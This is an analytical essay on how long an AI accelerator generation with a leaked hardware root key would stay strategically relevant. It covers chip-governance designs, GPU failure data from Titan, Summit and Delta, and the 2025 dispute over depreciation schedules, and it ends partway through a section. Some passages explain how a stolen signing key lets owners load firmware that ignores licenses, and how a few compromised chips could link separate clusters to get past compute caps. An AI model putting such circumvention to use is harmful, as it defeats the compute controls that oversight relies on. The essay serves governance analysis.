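# How long an ungoverned AI accelerator generation stays strategically relevant

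## What is an ungoverned accelerator generation, and when does it matter?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for neural network arithmetic, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Nvidia sells the best-known ones, its data-center GPUs. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei also make accelerators. Frontier developers may use more than 100,000 of these chips to train one model, and they also need a large fleet for inference, which is running the finished model to produce answers.

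People who want to govern AI are interested in accelerators because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make the leading ones, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. Some proposals would therefore have the chips enforce rules, secured by a master key that the manufacturer fixes in the hardware. If the key for one generation leaks, the rules no longer bind any chip in that generation, and the only remedy is to wait until those chips are no longer strategically relevant.

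A generation is a family of accelerators that share a design. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020 and followed it with the Hopper generation (the H100 and later the H200) in 2022. It announced Blackwell (the B200 and B300) in March 2024. Rubin, the newest generation, brought in $20 billion in its first big quarter, which ended in October 2026. That was nearly a fifth of the data-center revenue Nvidia announced for the period (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). A new generation therefore arrives roughly every two years, while older chips stay in use.

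Chips of different generations differ so much in speed that simply counting them is misleading. Their capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of an H100, about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. An A100 peaks at 624 trillion, so it counts as roughly a third of an H100, while a B200 counts as a little over two. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimated that all the accelerators sold by then amounted to more than 15 million H100-equivalents, with Blackwell already displacing Hopper in sales. That total is now out of date, and it includes chips that will have failed since they were sold. The unit also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a good deal for what an old chip can run.

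### What the key protects

Governance through chips would work in two main ways, which *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls verification and operating licenses. Verification lets an outsider check an owner's claim about what a chip did, such as how much computation a training run used, without seeing the owner's code or data. An operating license is a permission to use the chip that expires. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which each license covers a set amount of computation. Once the chip has done that much, it slows down or stops until the owner gets a new license from the regulator or another issuer.

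Both functions depend on digital signatures, which are made with a private key and checked with the matching public key. In the licensing design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the license provider keeps the private key, and each chip holds the public key in memory that nobody can modify. The chip accepts a license only if the signature is valid, the license names that chip, and the license's serial number shows that it is not an old license being reused. The firmware, the low-level code that would carry out these checks, needs the same protection. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), chips with Secure Boot run only firmware signed by the manufacturer.

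Verification reverses this arrangement because the chip has to sign. The private key is therefore stored inside the accelerator, typically in fuses that the factory burns once or in read-only boot memory, as *BOLT* (2025) describes. "Root key" here means all this key material, which is fixed at manufacture and which every later check depends on.

Suppose a thief copies the private key the manufacturer uses to sign firmware for one generation. The thief can then sign firmware that ignores licenses, and every chip of that generation will load it as genuine. This is much worse than an owner extracting a secret from a single chip, because that owner gains control of only that chip, or can perhaps make another chip pose as it.

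A firmware update can't fix a leaked signing key, because the chip accepts any firmware signed with that key. In the CNAS design, a security module would block the chip from operating until the owner installed the patched firmware. That ought to work for a bug in ordinary firmware, but an owner who holds the stolen key can refuse the manufacturer's patch and install a home-made one instead. Many chips also reject firmware with a lower version number than the last one installed, but the owner can write in a higher number.

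The manufacturer could repair the damage only by replacing the key inside the chip, which the design deliberately prevents. A determined owner might be able to rewrite anything the manufacturer could rewrite remotely, so the key is stored in fuses or in boot memory, whose contents *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes cannot be digitally edited. A similar problem arose in 2018, when security researchers published a flaw in the read-only boot code of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch games console. Nintendo could correct the flaw in consoles it had yet to build, but not in the millions it had already sold. The flaw was a bug and not a stolen key, but both are permanent because neither the boot code nor the key can be rewritten in a finished chip.

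Designers can limit the damage from a stolen key in advance. They can fuse in a spare key and a way to retire the first one, though this helps only if the owner cooperates or the retirement happens before the owner loads rogue firmware. They can also require signatures from several parties, so that a thief has to steal several keys. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) raises this possibility for authorizing chip use. A manufacturer that discovers the theft in time can fuse a new key into later batches, so that only chips made before the change are vulnerable to the stolen one. None of these measures restores control over chips already held by an owner who has the stolen key and wants to use it.

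An "ungoverned generation" is a generation of chips whose built-in features no longer restrict what owners can do, because the generation's root key is compromised. "Ungoverned" refers only to the chips' own features. Laws still apply to the owners, and inspectors can still visit the building that houses the chips if they know where it is.

### Why the evidence comes from ordinary chips

As of early December 2026, there is no known public report of a lost governance key, but there are also very few such keys to lose. Current data-center GPUs have some of the features a governance key would need. Nvidia's confidential computing, which shields data while a chip processes it, relies on a device identity fused into the hardware, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains. But no regulator uses that identity to license computation, and *Mechanisms to Verify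 International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear how robust current versions are against attackers.

The closest thing to chip governance in use is Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets Nvidia's customers confirm the identity and location of their GPUs for US export-control audits. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said the tool covered just over 100,000 GPUs and announced that it would require it for cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in renting out GPUs. Until then it was largely opt-in, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. The tool is software and has no license that could stop a chip from working. Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips. It was one of three chip-security bills that might be added to the Senate's defense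 bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

A leak from a chip designer is plausible. *NVIDIA Hit with a massive 650GB data theft claim by INC Ransom* (Naprys, 2026) reported on December 3, 2026 that an extortion group claimed to have taken Nvidia's engineering files and executives' contact details. Nvidia had not confirmed the theft, and stealing engineering files is not the same as stealing signing keys.

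There is no case to study, so the evidence has to come from ordinary accelerators. These are a good substitute for most purposes, because a chip whose governance has failed breaks down at the same rate as any other and draws the same power. Nearly every accelerator in the world today is also ungoverned in one sense, because it never had governance features, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that this pool grows for as long as secure designs are delayed. The comparison is weaker where owners' behavior matters. A manufacturer might refuse spare parts and software support to a rogue owner, which would shorten the chips' lives. But someone who wants to avoid the rules would pay extra for a chip that no longer enforces them, and would look after it.

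### Four clocks on one chip

People who ask how long an accelerator lasts can mean at least four different things.

One is physical survival, the time until the chip fails and nobody can or will repair it. A fleet loses a fraction of its chips each year, so the generation has no single end date.

Another is the accounting estimate of useful life, the number of years a company expects to use its accelerators. The company spreads their cost over that period. The estimate affects reported profits, and in 2025 investors and companies argued over whether it was too generous, but it doesn't affect the hardware, which computes just as fast after its book value reaches zero.

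A chip's economic life is the period during which it earns more than it costs to run, counting what its electricity and floor space could earn if used for something else. A working chip's economic life can end early if the data center is short of power and a newer chip would do far more computation with the same supply. If power is plentiful and customers are waiting for capacity, the same chip may earn money long after accountants have written it off.

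Frontier training is usually the first use of an accelerator generation to end. The developers of the strongest models shift their largest training runs to new hardware when they can get it, and the older chips move to inference, smaller experiments or other customers.

How long chips physically last deserves more weight in governance than it gets in commercial arguments. A cloud company retires a working chip because it has something better to replace it with. A government or company that cannot buy anything better has no such reason, and a government can run chips at a loss for as long as it likes. Accounting lives and resale prices reflect what ordinary owners do, so they may not show how long the owners who matter most for governance will keep using their chips.

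All four clocks start when the chip goes into service, but the problem starts when the key leaks. If the key leaks four years after launch, much of the generation's life is over. If it leaks in the first months and the thief keeps the theft secret, the manufacturer may go on selling compromised chips for another two years.

### Three tests of relevance

Whether an ungoverned generation is still strategically relevant depends on the risk in question. Three yes-or-no tests cover the main risks. A generation passes a test if the answer is yes, which means it still poses that risk. It stops being relevant only when it fails all three.

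**Share.** To rival the governed compute of everyone else, the holders of the ungoverned chips need enough compute to train models near the frontier or to run AI systems in comparable numbers. Whether they have enough depends on their share of the world's compute, which falls as others build more, even if none of the old chips break. There is no sharp threshold. Holders with a third of the world's compute would plainly be rivals, and holders with a thousandth would not. In between, a lot depends on whether the chips belong to one owner or to hundreds.

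**Capability.** Could the stock, or some part of it that an owner can hide, train or run a model of concern, meaning one that the rules exist to prevent or control? Here the amount is absolute. If training the model takes *C* operations, and the owner has *N* chips that each perform *p* operations per second at best and achieve a fraction *u* of that in practice, the run takes

*T* = *C* / (*N* × *p* × *u*)

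seconds. The rest of the world's compute does not appear in the formula. *C* does, and it tends to fall over time as researchers find more efficient methods, so a fixed stock of chips can become more capable as it ages. Running a model that somebody else has trained takes far fewer chips than training one.

A small stock of ungoverned chips might also matter beyond the computing power it adds. One proposed rule would cap the number of chips that can work together. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could pass training updates between clusters that are supposed to be separate, and the governed chips would then do most of the prohibited computation.

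**Accounting.** Is so much compute unaccounted for that nobody can trust declarations? Under an agreement to limit training, each side declares what compute it has and the others check. If inspectors cannot trace a quantity of chips large enough to matter, they cannot tell an honest declaration from a false one, and each side has reason to suspect the other of racing ahead. This can happen even when nobody is cheating. A compromised root key makes the problem worse because a chip's signed reports about itself may be forged.

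An ungoverned generation can fail the share test and still pass the capability test. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and 1 million of them belong to an ungoverned generation. That 5 percent is spread over many owners, so it fails the share test. One owner hides 20,000 of them, a thousandth of the world total. A training run of 10^26 operations can stand in for a model of concern, since a 2023 US executive order, now revoked, required developers to report runs above that size. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and a reasonable guess is that it sustains 40 percent of that. The hidden cluster would then perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second and finish the run in about 145 days, which passes the capability test.

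If the world's total grows to 80 million H100-equivalents, the ungoverned share drops from 5 percent to 1.25 percent, but the hidden run still takes 145 days. If inspectors then search for the whole generation and find all but 3 percent of it, the missing 30,000 H100-equivalents could do the same run in a little over three months. The owners may have scrapped those chips years ago, but inspectors can't tell unless somebody kept the dead chips.

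## How long do data-center GPUs physically last?

The hidden cluster in the last example could finish its training run only if most of its chips still worked, and they probably would for a long time. In the most relevant published record, the operators replaced less than 1 percent of their GPUs a year. The worst record comes from an older supercomputer called Titan, where a faulty circuit board part made thousands of GPUs fail, starting when they were about three years old.

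Failure rates reported in the press vary widely, partly because people count different things. An error is an event that the GPU or its driver logs, and a restart often clears it. An interruption is an error that stops a running job. A replacement happens when staff give up on a GPU and install another. For an ungoverned generation, the relevant measure is the attrition rate, the fraction of its chips permanently lost each year. The replacement rate is the closest published measure of this.

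### Titan's bad resistors

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee installed the Titan supercomputer in late 2012 and retired it in August 2019. Titan had one Nvidia K20X GPU in each of its 18,688 nodes (separate computers). HotHardware's *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification* reported that Titan completed only 92 to 93 percent of its work in an early 14-day stress test, short of the required 95 percent. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, by Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, reports that Titan later had one failure a week, while its planners had projected one a day. If each failure had destroyed a GPU, Titan would have lost about 0.3 percent of its GPUs a year.

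Failures began to rise in July 2015. Many showed up as double-bit errors, in which two bits in the same word of memory flip and the GPU can detect the error but can't correct it. These errors caused 58 job failures in all of 2015, then 47 in the first two months of 2016. At worst, Titan lost 12 nodes a day, more than 80 times the early failure rate. At that pace, it would have lost 23 percent of its nodes in a year.

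The cause was a resistor on the GPU boards that lacked protection against sulfur, according to Wang, Oral and colleagues in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System*. Silver sulfide formed on the resistor until the circuit broke, and the GPU then stopped working permanently, although the chip itself was undamaged. This could happen even to an idle GPU, as long as its board had power. GPUs near the top of a rack failed sooner because the air there was warmer.

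*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the 19,319 GPUs installed in Titan before 2016. It counts 3,093 that failed with double-bit errors and 1,127 that lost contact with their host computer, together 22 percent of the total. Failures of the second kind peaked at an age of around three and a half years, as did one of two clusters of double-bit failures. Oak Ridge had replaced 9,500 GPUs by July 2017, many of them before they failed. The defect would have caused more failures if those GPUs had been left in place.

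Few of the GPUs installed from 2016 onward failed, but they were at most about three and a half years old when Titan shut down, so how they would have aged after that is unknown. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) reports a total of more than 100,000 GPU-years for Titan, where a GPU-year is one GPU running for one year. Dividing the number of failures by that total gives an average failure rate of roughly 4 percent a year, although the rate was close to that average in hardly any year.

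I think the most useful thing about Titan is how little its first two years revealed about the next two.

### Two later machines

Oak Ridge's next big supercomputer, Summit, had 27,756 V100s, the Nvidia data-center GPU that preceded the A100. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding et al., 2024) analyzed its error logs from January 2020 to May 2022 and found 295 double-bit errors on 112 GPUs, or 0.4 percent of Summit's GPUs. Of these 112, 33 had more than one double-bit error, and Oak Ridge decommissioned 11 of the 33. The monthly number of double-bit errors stayed about level, so there was no sign of the memory wearing out.

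This is encouraging, but the study covers only memory errors, and GPUs can fail in other ways. Summit's GPUs were also lightly used by the standards of AI training. Their average power draw over the study clustered around 21, 49 and 76 watts, while a V100 of this type can draw 300. Oles and colleagues found that heavier lifetime use made memory errors more likely. The software blogger Sean Goedecke looked for evidence that Oak Ridge had to buy a second set of GPUs for Summit, which ran until 2024, and found none. This suggests that Summit's GPUs didn't fail on the scale that Titan's did, but it isn't enough to estimate a failure rate.

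The best figures for the chips that matter now come from Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA). *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) followed 448 of its A100s for 895 days and 608 of its H100s for 146 days. The operators replaced four A100s that would not boot and two H100s with memory faults. The annual replacement rate was therefore 0.36 percent for the A100 and 0.82 percent for the H100.

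Six replacements are too few to estimate failure rates precisely. If GPUs fail at random and at a steady rate, the 95 percent confidence interval is 0.1 to 0.9 percent a year for the A100, based on four replacements, and 0.1 to 3 percent for the H100, based on two. The data therefore can't show that H100s die faster than A100s, even though the measured H100 rate is more than twice as high. The evidence that the H100's memory is more error-prone is stronger, because errors are far more common than replacements. *Story of Two GPUs* found that memory errors occurred 3.2 times as often per GPU on the H100 as on the A100, while other critical parts of the chip had improved.

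Delta's rates may be too low for a hard-driven AI cluster, because its A100s were busy only 51 percent of the time and its H100s 41 percent. The count also seems to leave out GPUs that went bad while staff were still testing the machine. Six of Delta's 848 GPUs of the A100's generation had double-bit errors, mostly during testing, and according to the study, the operators presumably replaced them. But counting them would add a one-time initial loss of under 1 percent, which wouldn't change the overall loss much.

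The bigger gap is that Delta's records cover only young GPUs. Its A100 record ends at about two and a half years, when Titan's failures were only beginning to climb, and its H100 record covers less than five months.

### Where the 9 percent comes from

People often say that 9 percent of GPUs fail each year. Mammadli's *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* attributes this figure to David Bader, who teaches data science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, but doesn't say how he arrived at it. The figure matches one that others have calculated from Meta's paper on Llama 3, a family of language models released in 2024.

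Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, goes through the numbers. Meta trained on 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days. It put 148 of them down to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. Scaled up to a year, that is

(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 0.09

or 9 percent. The arithmetic is right, but it gives interruptions per GPU per year, and Meta was not counting GPUs that it threw away.

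The difference is large because thousands of GPUs train one model in lockstep, so a fault in any of them can stop them all. The operators then restart the run from its last saved state, and the faulty GPU can often rejoin after a reset. Memory faults are especially fixable. An A100 can replace bad rows of memory with spare ones up to 512 times.

A single bad GPU can also cause repeated interruptions. On Summit, the median time between repeated double-bit errors on the same GPU was 20 hours. On Delta, one GPU produced 99 percent of the 38,905 errors in the most common category. Delta's A100-generation GPUs had more than 63,000 errors of all kinds, but the operators replaced only four A100s.

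So 9 percent is probably near the most that Meta lost to these faults. It is also extrapolated from 54 days, and a new cluster may have more faults than one whose weak GPUs are already gone. The errors mostly cause lost time. *Story of Two GPUs* estimated that operators of larger systems would need about 5 percent more GPUs than their jobs use, to cover for those being reset or repaired.

### The claim of one to three years

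A more dramatic claim is that a GPU under heavy use lasts only one to three years. Zeoli traced it to a single 2024 post that quoted an unnamed architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company. No fleet data that others could check supported it.

Delta replaced four of its 448 A100s in 895 days, which is hard to reconcile with the claim. If A100 lifetimes were spread evenly between one and three years, more than 300 would have died in that time. Even if chips that are busy half the time age at half the speed, more than 50 would have died on the same assumption.

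Alphabet's head of infrastructure said in October 2025 that the company had seven- and eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilization. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, has said much the same about GPUs the company shipped six years earlier. Both have an interest in chips seeming durable, and their statements cover only the chips that still work, not how many failed. But three years can't be the limit if some chips are still running at more than twice that age.

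Part of the confusion may come from mixing up how long a GPU works with how long it stays useful. Mammadli reports that several experts expect a top GPU to train large models for 18 months to three years, then do lighter work for several more years. Tim DeStefano of Georgetown University, quoted in the same article, estimates that GPUs physically last five to 10 years but have a shorter economic life.

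### How long operators actually keep them

Cloud companies offer another check, because they announce when they will stop renting out a GPU model. The K80 left both Google's cloud and Microsoft's Azure at about seven years, according to Zeoli. Azure withdrew the V100 in September 2025 at eight years, and Google shut down its last P100s on September 21, 2026, at nine. Zeoli seems to count the K80 and P100 from their arrival in the cloud, since Nvidia had announced them earlier, in 2014 and 2016. None of these retirements happened because the GPUs had stopped working.

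These are the ages of products, not of individual chips. A cloud company can keep offering a GPU model for nine years while chips steadily fail, and it may have installed some of those chips years after the first. But the ages show that enough chips survived for the service to be worth running.

Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, works its GPUs much harder than Delta does. In *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026) describe the operators' usual practice as five to six years of intensive computing, with the machines busy 85 to 94 percent of the time, followed by several years of lighter use. For the 1,456 H100s that Jean Zay added in 2024, they assume six intensive years and four lighter ones. No H100 is close to ten years old, so this is still a plan, but it rests on experience with earlier GPUs and directly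 addresses the worry that heavy use destroys a GPU in three years.

Nvidia's software support ends on a similar schedule. CUDA is the platform that programmers use to write software for Nvidia's GPUs. Version 13.0, released in August 2025, dropped support for the V100 eight years after its launch, along with the P100. CUDA 12.0 had dropped support for the K80 in December 2022. These GPUs can still run older versions of CUDA and any program built with them, but not newer versions of CUDA.

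### From failure rates to survivors

If a generation loses a constant fraction *a* of its remaining chips each year and nobody replaces them, the fraction still working after *t* years is (1 − *a*)^*t*. The table gives this fraction for four annual loss rates.

| Annual loss | Alive after 3 years | Alive after 6 years | Alive after 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98.5% | 97.0% | 95.6% |
| 3% | 91.3% | 83.3% | 76.0% |
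| 9% | 75.4% | 56.8% | 42.8% |
| 30% | 34.3% | 11.8% | 4.0% |

The lowest rate, 3 percent a year, is at the top of the plausible range for Delta's H100s and a little below Titan's lifetime average. It also roughly matches a Hacker News comment that Goedecke found, which said that an academic cluster had lost less than 20 percent of its GPUs in six years. That is an anecdote, but it would mean at most 3.7 percent a year. Even at 9 percent, the rate that comes from misreading Meta's figures, more than half the chips still work after six years. A generation would disappear quickly only at a rate of around 30 percent, which is higher than Titan's at its peak.

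No real fleet stays at the loss rate in one row for long. At 0.5 percent a year, losing half the chips would take 138 years, which is implausible because parts eventually wear out. A generation could also fail the way Titan's GPUs did. If it lost 0.5 percent a year for three years and then a hidden defect raised the loss to 30 percent a year, about 34 percent of the chips would be left after six years and 12 percent after nine.

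This possibility deserves some weight, because chips of one generation tend to share boards and components as well as keys. But a regulator would be unwise to count on it, because the defect might never appear or might affect only one supplier's boards.

### Life without the manufacturer

All these records come from owners on good terms with their suppliers. The owner of an ungoverned generation might be cut off from spare parts, repairs and new software, and Titan's record gives some idea of the effects.

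Oak Ridge needed help from Nvidia and Cray, the company that built Titan, to work out what was wrong. Nvidia's statistical model predicted which GPUs would fail next, with an accuracy above 90 percent when the failures were at their worst. By then Nvidia had stopped making the K20X, so even a US national laboratory could not replace every GPU. Oak Ridge got its 9,500 replacements only because suppliers found or manufactured more. An owner under sanctions would have seen failures rise without knowing why, and would have had few replacements to install.

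After the replacements, Zimmer and colleagues assumed for planning that Titan would lose one node a day from the 9,500 newer GPUs and five a day from the 9,188 old ones, or about 4 and 20 percent a year. They calculated that a job on 4,000 of the newer GPUs would run for 57 hours between failures, and a job on 4,000 of the old ones for 11 hours. An owner with only the old GPUs could still train a model, but would have to save its progress more often and lose more time to restarts.

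The simplest way for such an owner to cope is to strip broken servers for parts. AI servers commonly hold eight GPUs, and if 83 percent of the GPUs still work, as in the 3 percent row after six years, only about 23 percent of the servers will have all eight working. By moving working GPUs out of incomplete servers and into others, the owner could fill about 83 percent of all the servers, provided the rest of each machine works. The owner can also salvage power supplies, cooling pumps and network equipment, which fail too, though many of these are easier to buy than a banned GPU.

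Oak Ridge also steered its largest jobs toward the reliable GPUs and ran small jobs on the doubtful ones, which an owner could do without a supplier's help. An owner could also run the chips cooler. Heat was the main factor speeding up failures on Titan, but Oles and colleagues found little connection between temperature and memory errors on Summit. Those errors were more closely associated with sharp swings in power, which an owner can limit if long life matters more than speed.

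Losing new drivers would hurt less than losing spares, at least at first. The last working version would keep running, and an isolated cluster has less need of security updates. But the owner would lose fixes for bugs that nobody has found yet. On Delta, a small processor inside the GPU that handles start-up and other tasks failed to respond more than 2,000 times, and faulty firmware is one known cause of such failures. Somebody with the stolen signing key could load corrected firmware, but would first have to write it, probably without Nvidia's source code. New AI software would also gradually stop supporting the old CUDA versions, and the owner would need engineers to adapt it.

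There is no record of a large modern GPU fleet run for years under these conditions, so any failure rate is a guess. Between 3 and 9 percent a year seems reasonable. That is well above Delta's rate because small faults that a supplier would normally repair become permanent. At those rates, 57 to 83 percent of the chips would still be working after six years.

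## What do depreciation schedules assume, and what did the 2025 dispute settle?

Several of the largest cloud companies also expect to use their servers for six years, according to their accounts. Unlike the survival rates above, that figure is management's estimate of how long the company will want the hardware. In late 2025 it set off a public argument over whether AI chips stop being useful after two or three years. If they do, an ungoverned generation might lose its strategic relevance much sooner than its failure rates suggest.

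### How a chip's price becomes an expense

Depreciation is the part of a machine's cost that its owner counts as an expense in each year of the machine's useful life. The big cloud companies generally use the straight-line method, which charges the same amount every year:

annual depreciation = (cost − expected resale value) / useful life

Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip. If the owner expects to use it for four years and then get nothing for it, the chip adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses. If the owner expects eight years, it adds $5,000 a year. The owner pays the same amount either way, but the eight-year assumption raises reported profit by $5,000 in each of the first four years and lowers it by $5,000 in each of the next four.

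Managers choose an asset's useful life, which US accounting rules define as the time their own company expects to use it. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) points out that two companies can therefore assume different lives for identical servers without either being wrong. A company that replaces its servers every three years should assume a three-year life and subtract the expected resale price from the cost. If it expects to sell the $40,000 chip for $16,000 after three years, its annual charge is $8,000. A company that keeps the same chip for six years, until it is worthless, charges $6,667 a year. The first company's annual charge is only a fifth higher, even though its assumed life is half as long.

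Managers can revise the useful-life estimate when they learn more, as long as auditors can check their reasoning. National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) explains that the rules treat this as a new estimate, not the correction of an error, so the company doesn't restate its past accounts. It spreads the book value, the part of the cost not yet depreciated, over the remaining years.

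This can distort the yearly expense. Suppose the owner starts with a four-year life and decides after two years that the chip will last six in total. The remaining $20,000 is then spread over four more years at $5,000 a year, less than the $6,667 a year the owner would have recorded by assuming six years from the start. If the owner instead assumes six years and scraps the chip after three, the remaining $20,000 becomes an expense all at once.

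### How the schedules have changed since 2020

The table shows how long six companies have assumed their servers will last. CoreWeave, the smallest of them, specializes in renting out GPUs.

| Company | Assumed life of servers, and when each estimate took effect |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 3 years; 4 from January 2020; 5 from January 2022; 6 from January 2024; back to 5 for some servers from January 2025 |
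| Alphabet | 3 years; 4 from January 2021; 6 from January 2023 |
| Microsoft | 3 years; 4 from July 2020; 6 from July 2022 |
| Meta | 4 years; 5 by 2023; 5.5 for most servers from January 2025 |
| Oracle | 4 years; 5 from June 2022; 6 from June 2024 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years from 2023 |

Until 2025 the useful-life estimates only went up, and the companies said this was because they were running their servers better. Amazon credited its 2022 extension to improvements in its hardware, software and data center designs, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Microsoft gave a similar reason that year. Amazon's extensions reduced its depreciation by $3.6 billion in 2022 and by $3.2 billion in 2024.

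In early 2025 Amazon cut the estimated useful life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five, while Meta raised its estimate to five and a half years. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute the cut to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, and put the extra depreciation for 2025 at $1.4 billion. Cooper reports that Amazon also took a charge of about $920 million for equipment it had decided to retire early. Meta expected its change to reduce its 2025 depreciation by $2.9 billion.

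Amazon didn't say which servers it meant, but the rapid growth in the change's effect suggests that the shorter life applies to much of what Amazon was buying in 2025, when it was spending heavily on AI. According to Hudson Labs' figures, the effect grew from $217 million in the first quarter to about $510 million in the fourth. Shortening the life of new equipment from six years to five raises the annual charge by a thirtieth of the equipment's cost, so the fourth-quarter figure would correspond to about $60 billion of new equipment, or roughly a third of all the servers and networking equipment Amazon had at the end of the year. That estimate is probably high, since the change has a bigger effect on equipment that is already partly depreciated.

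On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said it would assume that its data center and office buildings last 25 years instead of 15, citing its operating history and how it expects to use them. Hudson Labs found no change to the assumed life of Microsoft's servers in fiscal year 2025 or 2026.

Microsoft's latest annual report gives that life as "two to six years", a range too wide to be much use. Its other figures suggest that most of the equipment is toward the upper end. Depreciation in the year to June 2026, including buildings, totaled $34.3 billion. The servers, network equipment and software on Microsoft's books had originally cost about $174 billion, averaged over the year. Even if all the depreciation came from them, they would be losing about a fifth of their cost each year, which implies an average life of at least five years. The average could be somewhat shorter, because the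 $174 billion may include machines that are fully depreciated or not yet installed.

### Burry's charge

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for his bet against subprime mortgages, accused the hyperscalers (the largest data-center operators, such as Amazon and Microsoft) of inflating their profits by overstating how long their AI hardware would last. He called this "one of the more common frauds of the modern era", the phrase that opens *The AI Chip Depreciation Debate* (Shaffer, 2026), a business-school case on the dispute. Assuming that the companies really replace their hardware every two to three years, Burry estimated that they would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

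The assumed life matters most when a company has just started spending heavily. If a company begins buying $60 billion of chips every year, a three-year life makes its depreciation $20 billion in the first year, $40 billion in the second and $60 billion from then on. With a six-year life, depreciation starts at $10 billion and reaches $60 billion only in the sixth year. The longer life adds $90 billion to reported profits over the first five years, including $30 billion in the third, and nothing after that.

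But this works only if the company keeps the chips. If it scraps them after three years, it has to record the other half of their cost as an expense at that point.

Company write-offs provide a partial check on Burry's claim. The H100s that hyperscalers installed in 2023 turned three in 2026. If the companies were scrapping them at that age, they should be reporting very large write-offs. Amazon's $920 million charge is the right kind of evidence, but it was less than 1 percent of the $113 billion that its servers and networking equipment had cost by the end of 2024. Amazon wrote down another $610 million of assets in the fourth quarter of 2025, mainly because of its physical stores. The only write-downs Microsoft listed among the unusual items in its results for the quarter to June 2026 were at Xbox, its games business.

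This is evidence that the chips are still in use, but not that they are worth what the accounts show. As Rajgopal explains, US rules require a write-down only when the cash a company expects from its equipment falls below book value, and companies usually run this test on groups of assets. A company could therefore own many chips that had lost most of their resale value and never record a loss.

### The replies to Burry

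Nvidia replied within weeks that its customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years because they have seen the chips last and stay in use that long. The survival figures in the previous section support this. But Nvidia's sales depend on buyers wanting the newest chips. In March 2025, when Nvidia was selling Blackwell, chief executive Jensen Huang said "there are circumstances where Hopper is fine" but "not many", as quoted in AFP's *AI's $400 bn problem* (2025).

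The operators' main argument is that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer, as Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at a conference in November 2026. Microsoft had reported in July that it had quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot assistants since the start of the year. It credited chips, systems and software together, so the figure doesn't show how much software alone can do for an old GPU. Microsoft also said that customers wanted more capacity than it had, which is a good reason to keep its existing hardware running.

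Cooper, who writes for the investor site The Footnotes Analyst, has less at stake. He finds Burry's concern plausible and thinks the companies' estimates deserve scrutiny, but he doesn't find the estimates unreasonable. Companies have different replacement plans, so the gap between Amazon's and Meta's estimates doesn't show that either is manipulating its profits. Managers also have a reason to be realistic, because an estimate that is too long eventually leads to higher depreciation or a loss that they have to explain to investors.

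He thinks the accounting rules are the bigger problem. He complains that their treatment of new estimates made the later years of the $40,000 chip look too cheap. He also objects that US rules don't require companies to depreciate the parts of an asset separately, as international rules do when a part makes up a significant share of the cost.

Suppose a $100 million AI system consists of $60 million of GPUs that last four years and $40 million of power, cooling and other equipment that lasts nine. The average life, weighted by cost, is six years. Depreciating the whole system over six years gives an expense of $16.7 million a year. Depreciating the two parts separately gives $19.4 million in each of the first four years, made up of $15 million for the GPUs and $4.4 million for the rest. The single schedule therefore understates the early expense even though the average life is correct.

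National Law Review points out that US rules also allow methods that charge more of the cost in the early years, and that these may suit AI hardware better than straight-line depreciation because the hardware's resale value drops quickly at first. One such method, over six years, charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second, and so on down to 1/21 in the last. After three years, the $40,000 chip would have a book value of about $11,400, compared with $20,000 under straight-line depreciation.

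A chip can lose most of its value in three years and still run for six or more, which I think explains much of the disagreement. Burry is probably wrong if he means that companies switch their chips off after two or three years. He may be right that the chips lose value much faster than the accounts show, but that depends on how much old chips can earn, which we can't learn from depreciation schedules.

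### Kshirsagar's argument about competition

A month before Burry's accusation, Mihir Kshirsagar, who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, argued in *Lifespan of AI Chips* that companies were depreciating AI chips too slowly. He put the chips' useful life at one to three years. His main concern was competition between AI companies.

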